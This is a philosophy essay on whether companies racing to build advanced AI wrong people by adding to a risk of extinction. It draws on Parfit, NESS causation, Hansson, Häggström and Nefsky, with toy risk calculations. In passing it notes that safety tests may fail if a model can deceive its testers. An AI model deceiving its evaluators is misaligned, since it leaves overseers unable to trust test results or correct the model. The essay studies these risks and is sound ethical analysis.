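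None of this settles where a threshold should lie. Tarsney derives one from stochastic dominance, which favours an option if it is at least as likely as the alternative to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. His example is a man with tickets to a big game who may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a binding promise is the best outcome, breaking one is the worst, and if he made no promise, the game is better than painting. Painting then dominates the game when the probability that he promised is at least one half. That threshold may suit promises a person is unsure of having made, and it is less arbitrary than 28%. But a duty not to kill that allowed a 49% chance of killing everyone would offer people very little protection.

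### Killing and endangering

Tenenbaum thinks the mistake comes earlier, in treating a risky act as a fraction of a forbidden one. Multiplying value by probability makes sense for a consequentialist, who wants to bring about as much value as possible. Tenenbaum doubts that it makes sense for someone who thinks lying is wrong because it expresses disrespect. A statement with a one-in-ten chance of being a lie needn't be one-tenth as disrespectful as a lie.

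Tenenbaum treats killing someone, endangering them and exposing them to a trivial risk as different kinds of act, each with its own rule. He illustrates this with a theory that forbids killing, allows endangering a life only to secure a very significant good, and allows trivial risks for the sake of small goods. It might allow a high-speed car chase to stop a murderer, but not to get an apology from a rude driver. A parent could take a child with a severe nut allergy out in public, but couldn't hold a baby out of a high window for fresh air. The probability of death often helps determine which kind of act something is, but it may not be the only factor. Tenenbaum says he is a poor driver and a dreadful shot, so he might be more likely to kill a man by giving him a lift than by firing a few bullets at him from ten metres, yet only the shooting counts as endangering him.

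The account also explains why people must find things out before they act. A host who owes a vegetarian guest a vegetarian meal can't escape the duty by deliberately not asking. How much a person has to find out can depend on the stakes. In another of Tenenbaum's examples, a man charges children $20 to pet his llama, which he knows doesn't spit. Then he hears that the next child has an allergy to llama saliva that would leave her in agony for the rest of her life if it spat on her. He has learned nothing new about the llama, but it no longer seems right to say that he *knows* it won't spit, and letting her pet it would now be endangering her for profit.

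Tenenbaum responds to Jackson and Smith by accepting that permissible acts can add up to an impermissible course of action. Nobody may fire a six-chambered revolver at a woman when four of the chambers are loaded. Firing six revolvers at her, each with one chamber loaded, is no better, since the chance of hitting her is about two in three either way. In a milder case, a man brings his dog to work, where an unknown colleague has an allergy that would flare up only if she were stuck in a lift with the dog. The risk is trivial until he becomes the lift operator. Each ride is as safe as before, but bringing the dog every day would now endanger her. A person can also reasonably cycle to one concert through dangerous traffic and refuse to make the same trip daily for ten years.

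The weakness of this view is that it gives little guidance about when to judge a series of acts as a whole. Tenenbaum says that setting up a justice system is a different kind of act from holding a trial, whereas firing six revolvers is much like firing one. An AI company might say that it, too, is building an institution that society needs. But it can't deny that its acts form a series, because it plans successive models and raises money based on those plans. It would have to argue that people have reason to accept the risks of the whole series, as they do with the courts.

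### A right not to be exposed to risk

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a way to test such a claim. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* he describes how professional risk analysts often use "risk" to mean expected harm, which leaves out who bears the risk and who benefits. Hansson starts instead from each person's right, other things being equal, not to be exposed to risk by others. Exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Road traffic can pass this test because the people a driver endangers mostly benefit from road travel and deliveries, and impose similar risks in return. The man in the truck fails it in July because the children gain nothing from his shortcut.

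The race to build advanced AI has trouble passing this test. A subsistence farmer who never uses the technology would bear the same risk of extinction as an AI company's shareholders, who stand to become very rich, and she imposes no comparable risk on them. Defenders of the race can point to medicines and cheaper services that might eventually reach everyone, but they would have to show that she too gains enough to make the exposure worthwhile for her, not just that the total benefit is large.

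Consent can make a large risk permissible, as it does in surgery, but Häggström, drawing on Hansson's work, explains why the medical model doesn't extend easily to whole populations. If everyone has a veto, one objector can stop any project that affects many people, and technological progress would halt. Without a veto, Hansson thinks it is wrong to speak of informed consent, because the procedure "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström concludes that the companies need collective consent through democratic elections in which the public is well informed and AI risk is central to the campaign, and he sees nothing like that at present.

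This compromise is sensible, but a vote in the United States, where the leading companies are based, couldn't give consent on behalf of people in Kenya or Brazil. A majority also usually lacks the authority to risk the lives of a minority for its own convenience. Democratic approval would therefore strengthen a developer's case, but the developer would still need to justify the risk to the people who voted against it.

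### The taxi and the bridge

In August 2025, just before OpenAI released its model GPT-5, Häggström asked readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström thinks the head of OpenAI, Sam Altman, faced a similar choice over GPT-5. He thinks Altman had an even stronger obligation to hold back, because far more lives were at stake, nobody had a reliable estimate of the probability of disaster, and Altman, unlike the driver, was not asking the people he would put at risk.

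The example is persuasive largely because saving five minutes is trivial. If one passenger were dying and the hospital lay across the bridge, a 1% risk might be well worth taking, and AI companies believe that their products will do far more good than a quick taxi ride. Häggström acknowledges this difference in benefit but thinks the difference in harm matters more. Also, a probability that nobody can estimate might be below 1% as well as above it. He answers that developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a system. Similarly, the llama's owner couldn't defend himself by saying that nobody had proved it would spit. Häggström thinks developers can't show that the risk is small with current tests, which cover only a few of the situations a model will encounter and may fail if the model can deceive its testers.

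Physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, faced a similar problem when they wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and found it very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The project had tested the bomb in July 1945 with some uncertainty remaining. The atmosphere couldn't ignite, but those in charge didn't know that when they decided to go ahead.

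Häggström doesn't say exactly how much risk would be acceptable, but his limit is far below current risk levels, which he judges to be in double digits. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, gave a similar estimate of 10 to 25 percent in 2023. Häggström also reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept at most a 2 percent probability of extinction from AI, a limit Aaronson calls his "Faust parameter". Aaronson argues that many other things could destroy humanity and that advanced AI might prevent them.

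Someone who accepts a 2% risk still has to say whether it applies to a single release or to AI development as a whole. Aaronson meant the continued development of AI as a whole. Häggström warns that if Altman treated 2% as acceptable for GPT-5, the same allowance would presumably cover GPT-6, GPT-7 and every rival company's models. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance that humanity survives n releases is 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% after ten releases and less than one half after 35. Keeping the total risk over 35 releases at 2% would require a risk below about 0.06% per release, or roughly one in 1,700.

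As with the three developers, the risks may not be independent. The danger might depend mainly on one unknown fact, such as whether a standard training method produces systems that humans can control. Surviving the early releases would then be some evidence that later ones are safe, and the total risk would grow more slowly. But later models are more capable, so their risks may be higher. GPT-5 has come out without a catastrophe, but that was the likely result whether the risk was 2% or zero. The calculation shows that a company doesn't limit the total risk by applying a limit to each release separately.

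### Risks too small to count

Parfit warned against ignoring small chances when the stakes are enormous, but some decision theorists still think that people may disregard the very smallest. Martin Smith gives the example of driving to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend. Many people who would refuse to sacrifice a life to prevent any number of headaches would make this trip without worrying that they might kill somebody on the way. In Smith's other example, a stranger demands a man's wallet and threatens to start a nuclear war if he refuses. Surely the man may keep his wallet, even if there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the stranger would carry out the threat and kill several billion people, which amounts to several expected deaths.

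The simplest rule for ignoring small risks, which Smith calls *de minimis*, sets a threshold probability just above zero, discards every outcome less likely than that, and calculates expected utility from the rest. The result depends on how finely one divides the outcomes, which Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, counts among the serious drawbacks of ignoring even remote possibilities. A 2% chance of catastrophe this year can be divided into 8,760 chances of catastrophe in a particular hour, each about two in a million. If the threshold is higher than that, the rule discards them all and ignores the whole 2%. Smith proposes a different conception of risk, partly because of such difficulties.

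Even if some version of the rule works, it doesn't excuse a risk of several per cent. A 2% chance is twenty million times greater than the chance that the stranger is telling the truth. If the cut-off were high enough to exclude it, the taxi passenger should also disregard the 1% chance of a crash and jump the bridge to save five minutes. Much smaller risks are harder to judge. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He takes that figure very seriously but won't say that it alone makes the act wrong.

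### The contributor's share of the risk

If a catastrophe would kill everyone, each person bears the whole risk of it. A 2% chance of extinction gives each person a 2% chance of dying, whereas Tenenbaum's virus gives each person a one-in-seven-billion chance. In the toy model of three developers, the last to join the race adds 2.88 percentage points to the total risk, which raises everyone's chance of being killed by about one in 35. That increase is well above any plausible threshold for endangering people, and a company couldn't justify it to anyone it endangers by pointing to its profits.

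A contributor therefore breaches a strict duty if the risk it adds, counted over everything it plans to do, is more than trivial and it can't justify that risk to each person exposed. This holds even if the contributor is unlikely to cause the catastrophe or to affect whether it happens. A company that can't tell whether its added risk is trivial is like the llama's owner, and with stakes this high, its uncertainty counts against going ahead.

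The added risk may also be tiny or even negative. The tenth developer in the toy model adds less than one in a million, which some people would be willing to ignore. A slightly safer entrant lowers the total risk, even though its own system has a one-in-four chance of being the one that kills everyone. Whether it has a duty to stay out depends on whether the change in total risk or the risk from its own system matters. If it must justify itself to each person, it can say that they are all a little safer because it joined. But on Tarsney's test, a theory contains a real constraint against a kind of act only if it forbids one such act even to prevent several more in the future. If endangering everyone violates such a constraint, the entrant can't defend its one-in-four risk by pointing to the greater danger from its rivals.

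The more plausible measure for a strict duty is the risk that the contributor's own project will cause the catastrophe. Holding each competitor responsible for the total risk of the race would go too far. It would repeat the mistake of making a juror answer for every other jury, and a careful laboratory would have to close because a reckless one had opened. Choosing between the project's own risk and the risk it adds to the race makes little practical difference when the added risk is substantial, since the contributor endangers people on either measure. If the added risk is close to zero, a strict duty to abstain depends on whether a developer can wrong people by killing them when a rival would otherwise have killed them.

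## Overdetermined harm and causing without making a difference

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that two people shoot him at the same moment, and that either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes a difference to whether he dies, because the other's bullet would have killed him anyway. If an act can be wrong as a harm only when it makes a difference, neither shooter has done wrong by harming him, which Parfit calls absurd. Appealing to expected harm doesn't help when each shooter knows for certain that the other will fire, because neither then has any chance of making a difference.

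Parfit accepts that neither shooter harms the victim, in the sense of leaving him worse off than he would otherwise have been. But he argues that even if an act's own effects do not make it wrong, it can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The two shooters together kill their victim, since he would have lived if both had acted differently.

### Which acts belong to the set

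That test includes too many people. The victim would also have lived if the two shooters and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, even though Astaire had nothing to do with the death. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

This rule separates two poisoning cases. In both, X tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. In the first case, Y would have killed him with or without the poison. The man would have lived only if both had acted differently, so X and Y together harm him. In the second, Y kills him as the unavoidable side effect of saving someone else's life, and does so only because he knows the man is about to die. Without the poison, Y would not have killed him, so X alone is the smallest "group". Parfit concludes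 that X is the real murderer and that Y did what he ought to do, even though Y killed the man.

The rule has trouble when a group is larger than it needs to be. In the earlier case, eight people push an occupied car over a cliff when any six could have done it. The passenger survives if any three of them let go, so there are 56 smallest groups, and each pusher belongs to 21 of them. Parfit noticed the difficulty in a similar case, where five rescuers stand on a platform that needs the weight of only four. One could count everybody who belongs to at least one smallest group, which would include all eight pushers. Parfit instead added a rule about when someone has reason to join a group that is already large enough.

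A few years later, Parfit (1988) gave up the whole approach in *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, where he says that he never needed to appeal to sets of acts. One reason he gives is that the group is hard to define. He distinguishes what is objectively wrong, given all the facts, from what is subjectively wrong, given what the agent has reason to believe. The two shooters together act wrongly in the objective sense, but neither does so individually. Whether each deserves blame is a separate question. If neither knew about the other, each had every reason to think that he was killing someone, and a court could fairly punish each as a murderer. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each did wrong in agreeing, because the agreement made the other's shot more likely.

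That leaves the shooter who has agreed to nothing and is certain that the other will fire. Parfit says only that we must ask why he shot. He may have been obeying orders, or trying to spare the other man sole responsibility for the death, and such motives may deserve blame. On this view, there is nothing wrong with the shot itself. Many people will find that hard to believe. If it is true, a company that joined a race with decent motives, certain that its rivals would cause the disaster anyway, would have done nothing wrong as far as the harm was concerned. Parfit does think that each contributor should hold back if there is any chance that enough others will, and if holding back requires no sacrifice. Anyone who believes that the well-informed shooter wrongs his victim whatever his motive has to reject premise 2 of the marginal contributor's argument, which makes the wrongness of harming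 depend on making a difference.

One way to reject it is to look for a connection between the shooter and the death that doesn't depend on what the other shooter does. Petersson asks what makes an act belong to one of Parfit's sets, if not the difference it makes. The act might belong only because of its relation to the others, such as a joint plan, but the two shooters need not have one. Or it might belong because the acts share some causal feature.

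### A necessary element of a sufficient set

Lawyers traditionally ask whether an injury would have happened "but for" the defendant's act. This test fails for the two shooters, and also for good deeds. *Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees 2009) gives an example in which three walkers find a jogger trapped under a fallen tree. Two people could lift the trunk, but all three do. No single walker's effort was sufficient, and none was necessary, because the other two could have managed without it, so by the but-for test nobody caused the rescue.

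The NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed from earlier work by H. L. A. Hart, Tony Honoré and others, avoids this result. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". To find out whether an act caused an outcome, one goes through three steps:

1. Take the events that actually happened.
2. Look for a set of them, including the act, that was sufficient for the outcome.
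3. Remove the act from that set. If the remaining events are no longer sufficient, the act was a cause.

If the set consists of the first and second walkers, they can lift the trunk together but the second can't lift it alone, so the first walker's effort was a cause of the rescue. The same reasoning applies to the other two walkers. For the shooters, the set needs only one shot and background facts such as the victim standing in its path. These are sufficient for death, but wouldn't be without the shot, so each shooter caused the death.

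The but-for test removes the act but keeps everything else that happened, including the other man's shot, whereas the NESS test removes the act from only a selected part of what happened. Philosophers who analyse causation by what would have happened otherwise have reached a similar result by asking whether the effect would depend on one cause if the other were absent (Andreas and Guenther 2022). The victim's death would depend on the first shot if the second man had not fired.

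The test has been successful in law. In *Causation and the Law*, Fumerton and Kress (2001) judged Wright's work on causation the most influential of recent years. Wright (2023) reports in *Dialogues on Causation with Stapleton* that the highest courts of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States increasingly use his analysis. A defendant therefore doesn't disprove causation by saying that the injury would have happened anyway.

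### Overdetermination and pre-emption

In overdetermination, as when two bullets hit the same victim, both causes contribute to the effect. In pre-emption, as with the weapons scientist and his replacement, one cause produces the effect while another, which Strevens (2007) calls a "backup", is available to produce it if the first does not. Pre-emption is the other standard difficulty for the but-for test, since the effect would have happened without its actual cause.

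The poisoned man is an example, because Y's act kills him before X's poison can. The NESS test identifies Y's act, and not X's poison, as the cause only if applied with some care, because swallowing a lethal dose looks sufficient for death. The sufficient set has to include every step by which the poison would have killed him. He died before the last steps could take place, so the poison belonged to no complete set.

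Even when we know who caused a harm, it may be unclear what follows morally. Parfit discusses an old puzzle about a traveller who is about to cross a desert. One man poisons the traveller's water bottle, a second punctures it, and the traveller dies of thirst. The puncture caused him to die of thirst, but it also kept him from drinking poison. If the second man had made the hole for that reason, hoping the traveller would reach an oasis in time, we would say he was trying to save him. Causing someone to die in a particular way at a particular time can't be enough to count as killing him, or every doctor who saved a patient would be guilty of the patient's eventual death from something else.

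A technology race is closer to pre-emption than to the case of the two shooters. In the toy model of three developers, the first system to work either kills everyone or prevents any later system from doing so. If it kills everyone, its developer caused the deaths, and the other two were backups. This is true even if a rival would have done the same a month later, just as Y causes a man's death by shooting him when he has minutes to live. The losers' own systems would not have caused the deaths, but the losers might still be causes if their competition had made the winner careless.

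### Whether causes come in degrees

A contributor who admits to being a cause may claim to be only a very small one. Braham and van Hees try to make sense of such claims by counting the sets in which each party's act is a necessary element. An act either is or isn't necessary to a particular set, but it can be necessary to more or fewer sets. Each party's share is its count divided by the total for all parties.

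Each agent's share depends on which sufficient sets one counts. Suppose that a committee of five passes a motion if the chair votes for it, or if at least three of the other four do, and that all five vote for it. If one counts only sufficient sets in which every vote is necessary, the chair appears in one (the chair alone) and each of the others in three. The chair's share would then be 1/13 and everyone else's 3/13, although the chair can pass the motion alone and the others can pass it only if three of them vote for it. Braham and van Hees therefore count every sufficient set in which an agent's vote is necessary, even if other votes in the set are not. The chair's vote is necessary in 11 such sets and each of the others' in 3, which gives shares of 11/23 and 3/23.

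They also split each party's conduct into separate acts. Suppose three firms each pour a different toxin into a river, and any one of them would kill all the fish. Each firm has a share of one third. If the first firm buys the third and pours in both its toxins, dividing the shares by firm would give the two remaining firms half each, so the second firm's share would rise from a third to a half although it did nothing new. Dividing them by toxin gives the first firm two thirds and leaves the second with one third.

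Another of their examples shows that a contributor can help to cause an outcome it has no power over, which is awkward for marginal contributors. One firm dumps two litres of a toxin and another dumps half a litre, when one litre is enough to kill the fish. The small firm couldn't have killed the fish alone, and it couldn't have saved them by stopping. Yet its half litre and any half litre of the other firm's form a sufficient set in which both are necessary, so its half litre is a cause, with a share of one fifth.

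Philosophers disagree about whether causation comes in degrees. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, defends the idea and notes that everyday thought relies heavily on it, as when people ask which of two factories contributed more to a river's pollution. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, argue that we can make sense of such talk without degrees of causation, and that no single quantity could fill all the roles people expect them to fill. A strict duty doesn't depend much on the answer. Braham and van Hees accept that someone whose acts are only part of the cause can bear full responsibility, and Parfit denies that each of his two murderers deserves only half the blame of a lone murderer.

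### From causing to wronging

Being a cause of harm can't by itself breach a strict duty, because too many people are causes. Hitler's parents, for example, couldn't have known that his birth would be a necessary element of a set of events sufficient for millions of deaths. Knowingly causing a death isn't enough either. In the second poisoning case, Y knows that he is killing a man, and many people would agree with Parfit that he acts rightly. *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (Wright 2021) likewise separates who caused an injury from who is legally responsible and who must pay.

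Someone can also deserve blame without being a cause. Braham and van Hees describe five voters with 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, where a proposal needs 51 to pass. The first three vote for a proposal that will foreseeably harm an outsider. The first two have 55 votes between them, and neither could pass it with only the third voter's help, so the third voter's 15 votes are not a necessary element of any sufficient set. They would have been necessary to one if another of the small voters had also been in favour. The third voter avoided being a cause by luck, and Braham and van Hees suggest that he may still be blameworthy. A developer that builds a dangerous system and finishes second is in a similar position.

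Hindriks reports that Braham and van Hees later argued that everyone who contributes to a collective harm is in principle blameworthy, including people who drive for fun on Sundays. If this means that every contributor ought to have stopped, it goes too far, as a case in Budolfson's *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology* shows. A stampede will kill more and more people unless everyone stops, but nobody else is going to stop, and anyone who stops alone will almost certainly be trampled without saving anyone. Each runner's act is one of a set that together kill people, yet surely each runner should keep running. Executives in a technology race might describe their situation in much the same way, but a company that stays out of a race gives up a chance of profit, while the runner is escaping death, which is the kind of emergency for which a strict duty can make an exception.

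Budolfson also doubts that the familiar constraint against harming others covers people who make no difference. His main example is buying factory-farmed meat, on the assumption that one purchase never affects how many animals a farm raises. If so, the purchase adds nothing to any animal's suffering or to the farm's profits. He also argues that shoppers aren't the main cause of the cruelty. People in Australia and New Zealand buy meat in much the same way as Americans, but farmers there generally treat animals better, a difference he attributes to producers and governments. He contrasts shoppers with voters, who together are the main cause of who wins an election.

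This argument protects customers much better than developers. Budolfson says that producers are the ones who harm others in the ordinary way, and in a technology race the developers are the producers. A company whose system kills people can't say that the real cause lies further up the supply chain, though its customers and the firm that sells it office furniture perhaps can.

Budolfson still thinks some ways of benefiting from harm are seriously wrong even when they make no difference. Almost everything in the shops depends on oil companies that, in his view, routinely violate people's rights, so a ban on every connection with wrongdoing would leave people with almost nothing to buy. He thinks what matters is how essential the harm is to the act. Suppose a manufacturer makes a skin cream from a substance it can get only by painfully killing innocent people, and one victim is enough for 100,000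 bottles. An ordinary cream works almost as well, but its makers use so much fuel and so many bad suppliers that each bottle involves as much harm. Even if one more sale of either cream would make no difference, most people think a patient must choose the ordinary one.

Budolfson measures essentiality by how much the world would have to change for the act to succeed without the harm. He holds the laws of nature fixed and, less strictly, the available technology. A change in regulation could remove most of the harm behind the ordinary cream, but nobody could make the other cream without killing. Essentiality can also change over time. Budolfson supposes that in 1942 no one could have obtained certain medical knowledge without the Nazis' experiments on prisoners, but that researchers could easily obtain it by decent means today. That would explain why there were once strong reasons not to use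 the knowledge and why they have faded. In the version of his view that comes closest to a strict duty, people have a right that others not engage in activities whose success depends on harming them unjustly.

The proposal fits these examples well, but partly because Budolfson uses considered judgments about cases to decide which changes count as large, so the examples support it less independently than they seem to. The proposal is also hard to apply to a technology race. A developer can succeed without anyone dying, and would much prefer that nobody did. In this respect a catastrophe is more like the pollution involved in producing the cream's rival than the killing involved in producing the cream. Exposing people to the *risk* of catastrophe may be more essential to the developer's success. If nobody yet knows how to build a system without that risk, anyone who builds one now must impose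 it, though a later builder might not have to. That would support a duty to wait until someone has found a safer method, which is weaker than a duty never to build.

### Removal effects and shares

The toy model shows that different measures of a contributor's part in a risk can differ widely. The three removal effects (each developer's marginal risk, calculated as if it joined last) add up to only 8.64 of the 89.28 points of total risk. A regulator who measured each company's responsibility by its marginal risk would hold no one responsible for the other 80.64 points.

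The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among those who produce it, leaves no such remainder. It assigns each developer the average of what it would add across all the orders in which the developers could have joined. Each developer is equally likely to join first, second or third, so its share is (72 + 14.4 + 2.88) / 3, or 29.76 points, the same as in an equal division.

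| | Independent success | Perfectly correlated success |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 89.28% | 72% |
| Effect of removing one developer | 2.88 points | 0 |
| Sum of the three removal effects | 8.64 points | 0 |
| Equal share of the total | 29.76 points | 24 points |

In the right-hand column, all three developers succeed or fail together, so the total risk is the same 72% that one developer would pose alone. Judged by marginal risk, none of the three companies would be responsible for any of the 72% chance that one of them kills everyone. This defence is the same as the two shooters' and no more believable.

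Braham and van Hees reject the Shapley value as a measure of causation because it assumes that the shares in two separate situations can be added when the situations are combined. Their objection doesn't affect these figures, since any method that treats identical developers alike and divides the whole total among them gives the same shares. If everyone dies, exactly one developer's system has killed them, so each developer's 29.76% share is also the chance that its system kills everyone.

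This match depends on the developers being identical. The slightly safer third developer, whose entry lowers the total risk, has a Shapley share of 24.4 points but a 26.5% chance of being the one that kills everyone. A duty not to kill would most naturally apply to the 26.5% chance, though we can't prove this by calculation.

A person's share of the good a group does is a bad guide to what that person should do. In one of Parfit's rescue cases, four people standing on a platform can save a hundred miners, and a fifth could join them or save ten other people elsewhere. If he joins, his share is twenty lives, which is more than ten, but the ten people die and no additional miners are saved. In another case, only four people are available, and one of them could save fifty people elsewhere. His share of the rescue is only 25 lives, but if he leaves, all hundred miners die. In both cases he has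 to compare what will happen if he helps the miners with what will happen if he goes elsewhere.

The same is true of reducing a risk. Suppose a foundation can either persuade one of the three independent developers to quit or fund research that raises every developer's chance of making a safe system from 10% to 15%. The first option removes 2.88 percentage points of risk and the research removes 4.96, but a foundation that went by shares would expect the first option to remove 29.76.

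A developer's share of 29.76 points doesn't show that it ought to withdraw, because most of that risk would remain if it did. Even if its removal effect were zero, it wouldn't follow that the developer may stay in the race, unless the duty not to kill is a duty to reduce the number of deaths. Anyone who thinks that the well-informed shooter wrongs his victim rejects that view of the duty.

Even when each developer's removal effect is zero, the developers could still prevent the catastrophe together. In the correlated version, all three would have to withdraw. One or two withdrawals would save nobody, but a third would remove the entire 72 points. Parfit describes a conditional agreement for such cases, in which each party promises to act on condition that all the others make the same promise. He thought unanimity would be hard to get in a large group. Here the group is only three companies,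 though each would have to trust the other two to keep their word.

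## Superfluous contributions and the reason to hold back

The NESS test identifies who caused a harm after it has happened. But someone deciding whether to join a race needs to know beforehand whether he has any reason to stay out if the others will do enough to cause the harm without him. People can help to cause an outcome without having had any reason to do so. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, imagines passengers bailing out a sinking ship with buckets, while infallible pumps are set to start just before it is too late. If the passengers bail fast enough, each bucketful helps to save the ship, but the pumps would have saved it even if nobody had bailed.

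### What makes an act superfluous

The passengers' efforts are superfluous. Loosely, the outcome already has enough contributions, so there seems to be no reason for or against making another. Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* quotes the exact definition from Nefsky's 2017 paper "How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference". An act that could be part of what causes an outcome is superfluous unless, at the time of acting, the outcome might fail to come about at least partly because there are too few acts of that kind.

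Nefsky illustrates the last part with a parking meter. A driver sees that the meter is paid until six o'clock, when parking becomes free, and adds more money anyway. She might still get a ticket for parking over the line, but she can't get one for lack of money in the meter, so the money she added is superfluous.

Nefsky argues that an act need not be superfluous just because it makes no difference. Her main example comes from Parfit. Ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in the desert, and ten thousand other people each have a pint of water they can pour into a cart. The water will be shared equally among the men. One pint gives each man a single extra drop, too little to affect how he feels. But the men might go on suffering because too few people give, so giving a pint could help. Voters often feel that they are making real progress towards electing someone without supposing that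 their vote will decide the result, and Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, thinks they are right.

### When staying out can help

In a race, the outcome to bring about is that the catastrophe doesn't happen, and the relevant acts are those of staying out. Asker states Nefsky's account as two conditions. For a competitor's staying out to help, both of these must be true when it decides:

1. The catastrophe might happen at least partly because too few competitors stay out.
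2. The world might avoid the catastrophe at least partly because enough competitors stay out.

The first is true of almost any dangerous race. The second is harder to meet. If two rivals are sure to continue, the world might still escape, because the technology might not work or might turn out to be safe, but it won't escape because enough competitors stayed out. (This assumes that the rivals would succeed whenever this competitor would. If they might fail where it would have succeeded, staying out can help even though they are certain to keep trying.)

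Nefsky calls a case "open" if the outcome depends on what people do from now on, and "closed" if it doesn't. In a closed version of the desert case, Bill Gates has set up a perfectly reliable machine that will fill the cart no matter how many people give. A case can be closed in one respect and open in another. Some climate damage is now inevitable, but its severity still depends on future emissions. Similarly, it may be inevitable that somebody will build a dangerous system, but when they build it and how much they test it still depend on who competes.

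Competitors who say that the others will "certainly" continue usually mean that they very probably will, which leaves the case open. Nefsky's conditions require only a possibility that enough others will hold back, so a company that gives its rivals a 5% chance of stopping has a reason to stay out.

### Making an outcome more secure

The philosophers Gunnemyr and Touborg think Nefsky's account produces too many reasons. In their example, two game-show contestants stand on opposite sides of a wall. Each wins a million dollars if both raise a hand or neither does. Both raise a hand and win. Each surely had a reason to raise her hand and no reason to keep it down. But keeping it down *could* have helped, since the other contestant might have kept hers down too, so Nefsky's account implies that each also had a reason to keep her hand down.

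One proposal is that an act matters if it makes a good outcome more secure or a bad one less so. An outcome's security depends on how much would have to change for things to turn out otherwise. Suppose two engineers notice a fault at a nuclear plant, and each presses a button that would have shut down the reactor on its own. Neither makes a difference to whether the reactor shuts down. But since both pressed, a disaster would have happened only if both had acted differently. If only one had pressed, a change in that engineer's action would have been enough. Each engineer therefore had a reason to press.

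The same idea applies to disasters that do happen. Three people keep boats on a lake whose ecosystem will collapse if two or more of them use a cheap toxic paint, and all three use it. If one had chosen the safe paint, the ecosystem would still have collapsed, but only one more owner, rather than two, would have had to switch to save it. In the desert case, if it takes 9,000 pints to relieve the men's thirst and 6,000 people have given one each, another donor cuts the number still needed from 3,000 to 2,999. The account also gives the right answer in the game show case, because once the other contestant has raised her hand, keeping one's own down turns a win into a loss.

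Security depends on every combination of choices open to the people involved, including choices they certainly won't make. Gunnemyr and Touborg defend this with a principle of moral harmony, which implies that if people together produce a worse outcome than they could have, at least one of them failed to act as he had reason to. Suppose each boat owner knows that the other two will use the toxic paint. If that left none of them with a reason to choose the safe paint, they would ruin the lake without anyone having ignored a reason. Parfit's later view conflicts with this principle, since he held that the two shooters act wrongly together although neither acts wrongly individually.

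Counting choices that nobody will make creates a problem for the security account. Nefsky, arguing against a different theory, points out that if everyone in her city walked down the same quiet street at once, people would die in the crush. That gives her no reason to avoid the street on an ordinary day. Yet if she walks there, one fewer person is needed for a crush, so on the security account she seems to have a reason to stay at home. A defender could say that people across town aren't involved in the situation, or that the reason is negligible. But Gunnemyr and Touborg deliberately leave aside how strong such reasons are, which a marginal contributor needs to know.

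### Restraint until there is a collective solution

Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, turns Nefsky's reason into a duty. Kahn is concerned with harms that arise when many people act without coordinating, and that are worse than the sum of the wrongful harm each person does. She argues that people have a pro tanto duty to avoid acts of a kind that is likely to combine into serious harm soon, as long as restraint could help prevent it. This duty of restraint lapses if the harm becomes inevitable.

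A blanket ban on acts that sometimes add up to harm would be simpler, but it would forbid any affluent person to move to a working-class neighbourhood, because enough such moves cause gentrification. Parfit's early rule requires less restraint, because it applies only to the smallest group that could have prevented the harm. Kahn tests it with a case in which twenty people release one chemical into a lake, thirty release a second, and forty release a third. Each chemical is harmless alone, but the three together produce a gas that kills six people. Parfit's rule requires only the twenty to stop, so if one of them ignores it, the six die. Kahn would ask all ninety to stop, which she thinks is fairer and more reliable.

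Requiring all ninety people to hold back is more reliable than requiring only the twenty, but how much more depends on how well people comply. If each person independently obeys with a probability of 95%, a requirement on the twenty prevents the gas 36% of the time, and one on all ninety prevents it 56% of the time. Even with all ninety, six people would still die in almost half of cases. Kahn regards the duty of restraint as a stopgap until there is an institution, usually a government, that can assign each person a task and enforce it. In her view, people's main duty is to work together for such an institution, which would also assure those who hold back that they aren't doing so in vain.

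This order of priorities suits a technology race. A company that says it can't afford to stop alone admits that it could stop more easily under an agreement or a law, so on Kahn's view it should work for one. A company that lobbied against such a law while using the lack of one as an excuse would breach this duty, even if it were right that stopping alone is useless.

### Two races

Suppose firm A is deciding whether to leave a race with firms B and C. As in the correlated version of the three-developer model, all three succeed or fail together, and the risk of catastrophe stays at 72% unless all three withdraw.

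In the first race, B will stop if both A and C do. If A and B were the only competitors, A could remove the whole risk by leaving. With C in the race, A can't be sure that leaving will reduce the risk. But if there is a 10% chance that C will stop regardless of what A does, A's withdrawal has a 10% chance of removing 72 percentage points of risk. On average, that is a reduction of 7.2 points, or 576 million fewer expected deaths. In the second race, B and C will certainly continue.

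| Account | B would stop if the others did, and C might stop | B and C will certainly continue |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Reason to leave (7.2 points) | No reason |
| Helping | Reason to leave | No reason |
| Security | Reason to leave | Reason to leave |
| Duty of restraint | Applies | Lapses |

All four accounts agree about the first race, but in the second, only the security account gives A a reason to leave. If A left, two firms rather than three would have to change course to prevent the catastrophe. But this would be equally true if B and C were wavering. On the security account, A's reason depends on how many firms would have to change their minds, regardless of how likely they are to do so, which is surely what A would want to know before giving up its business.

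### Whether these reasons have any weight of their own

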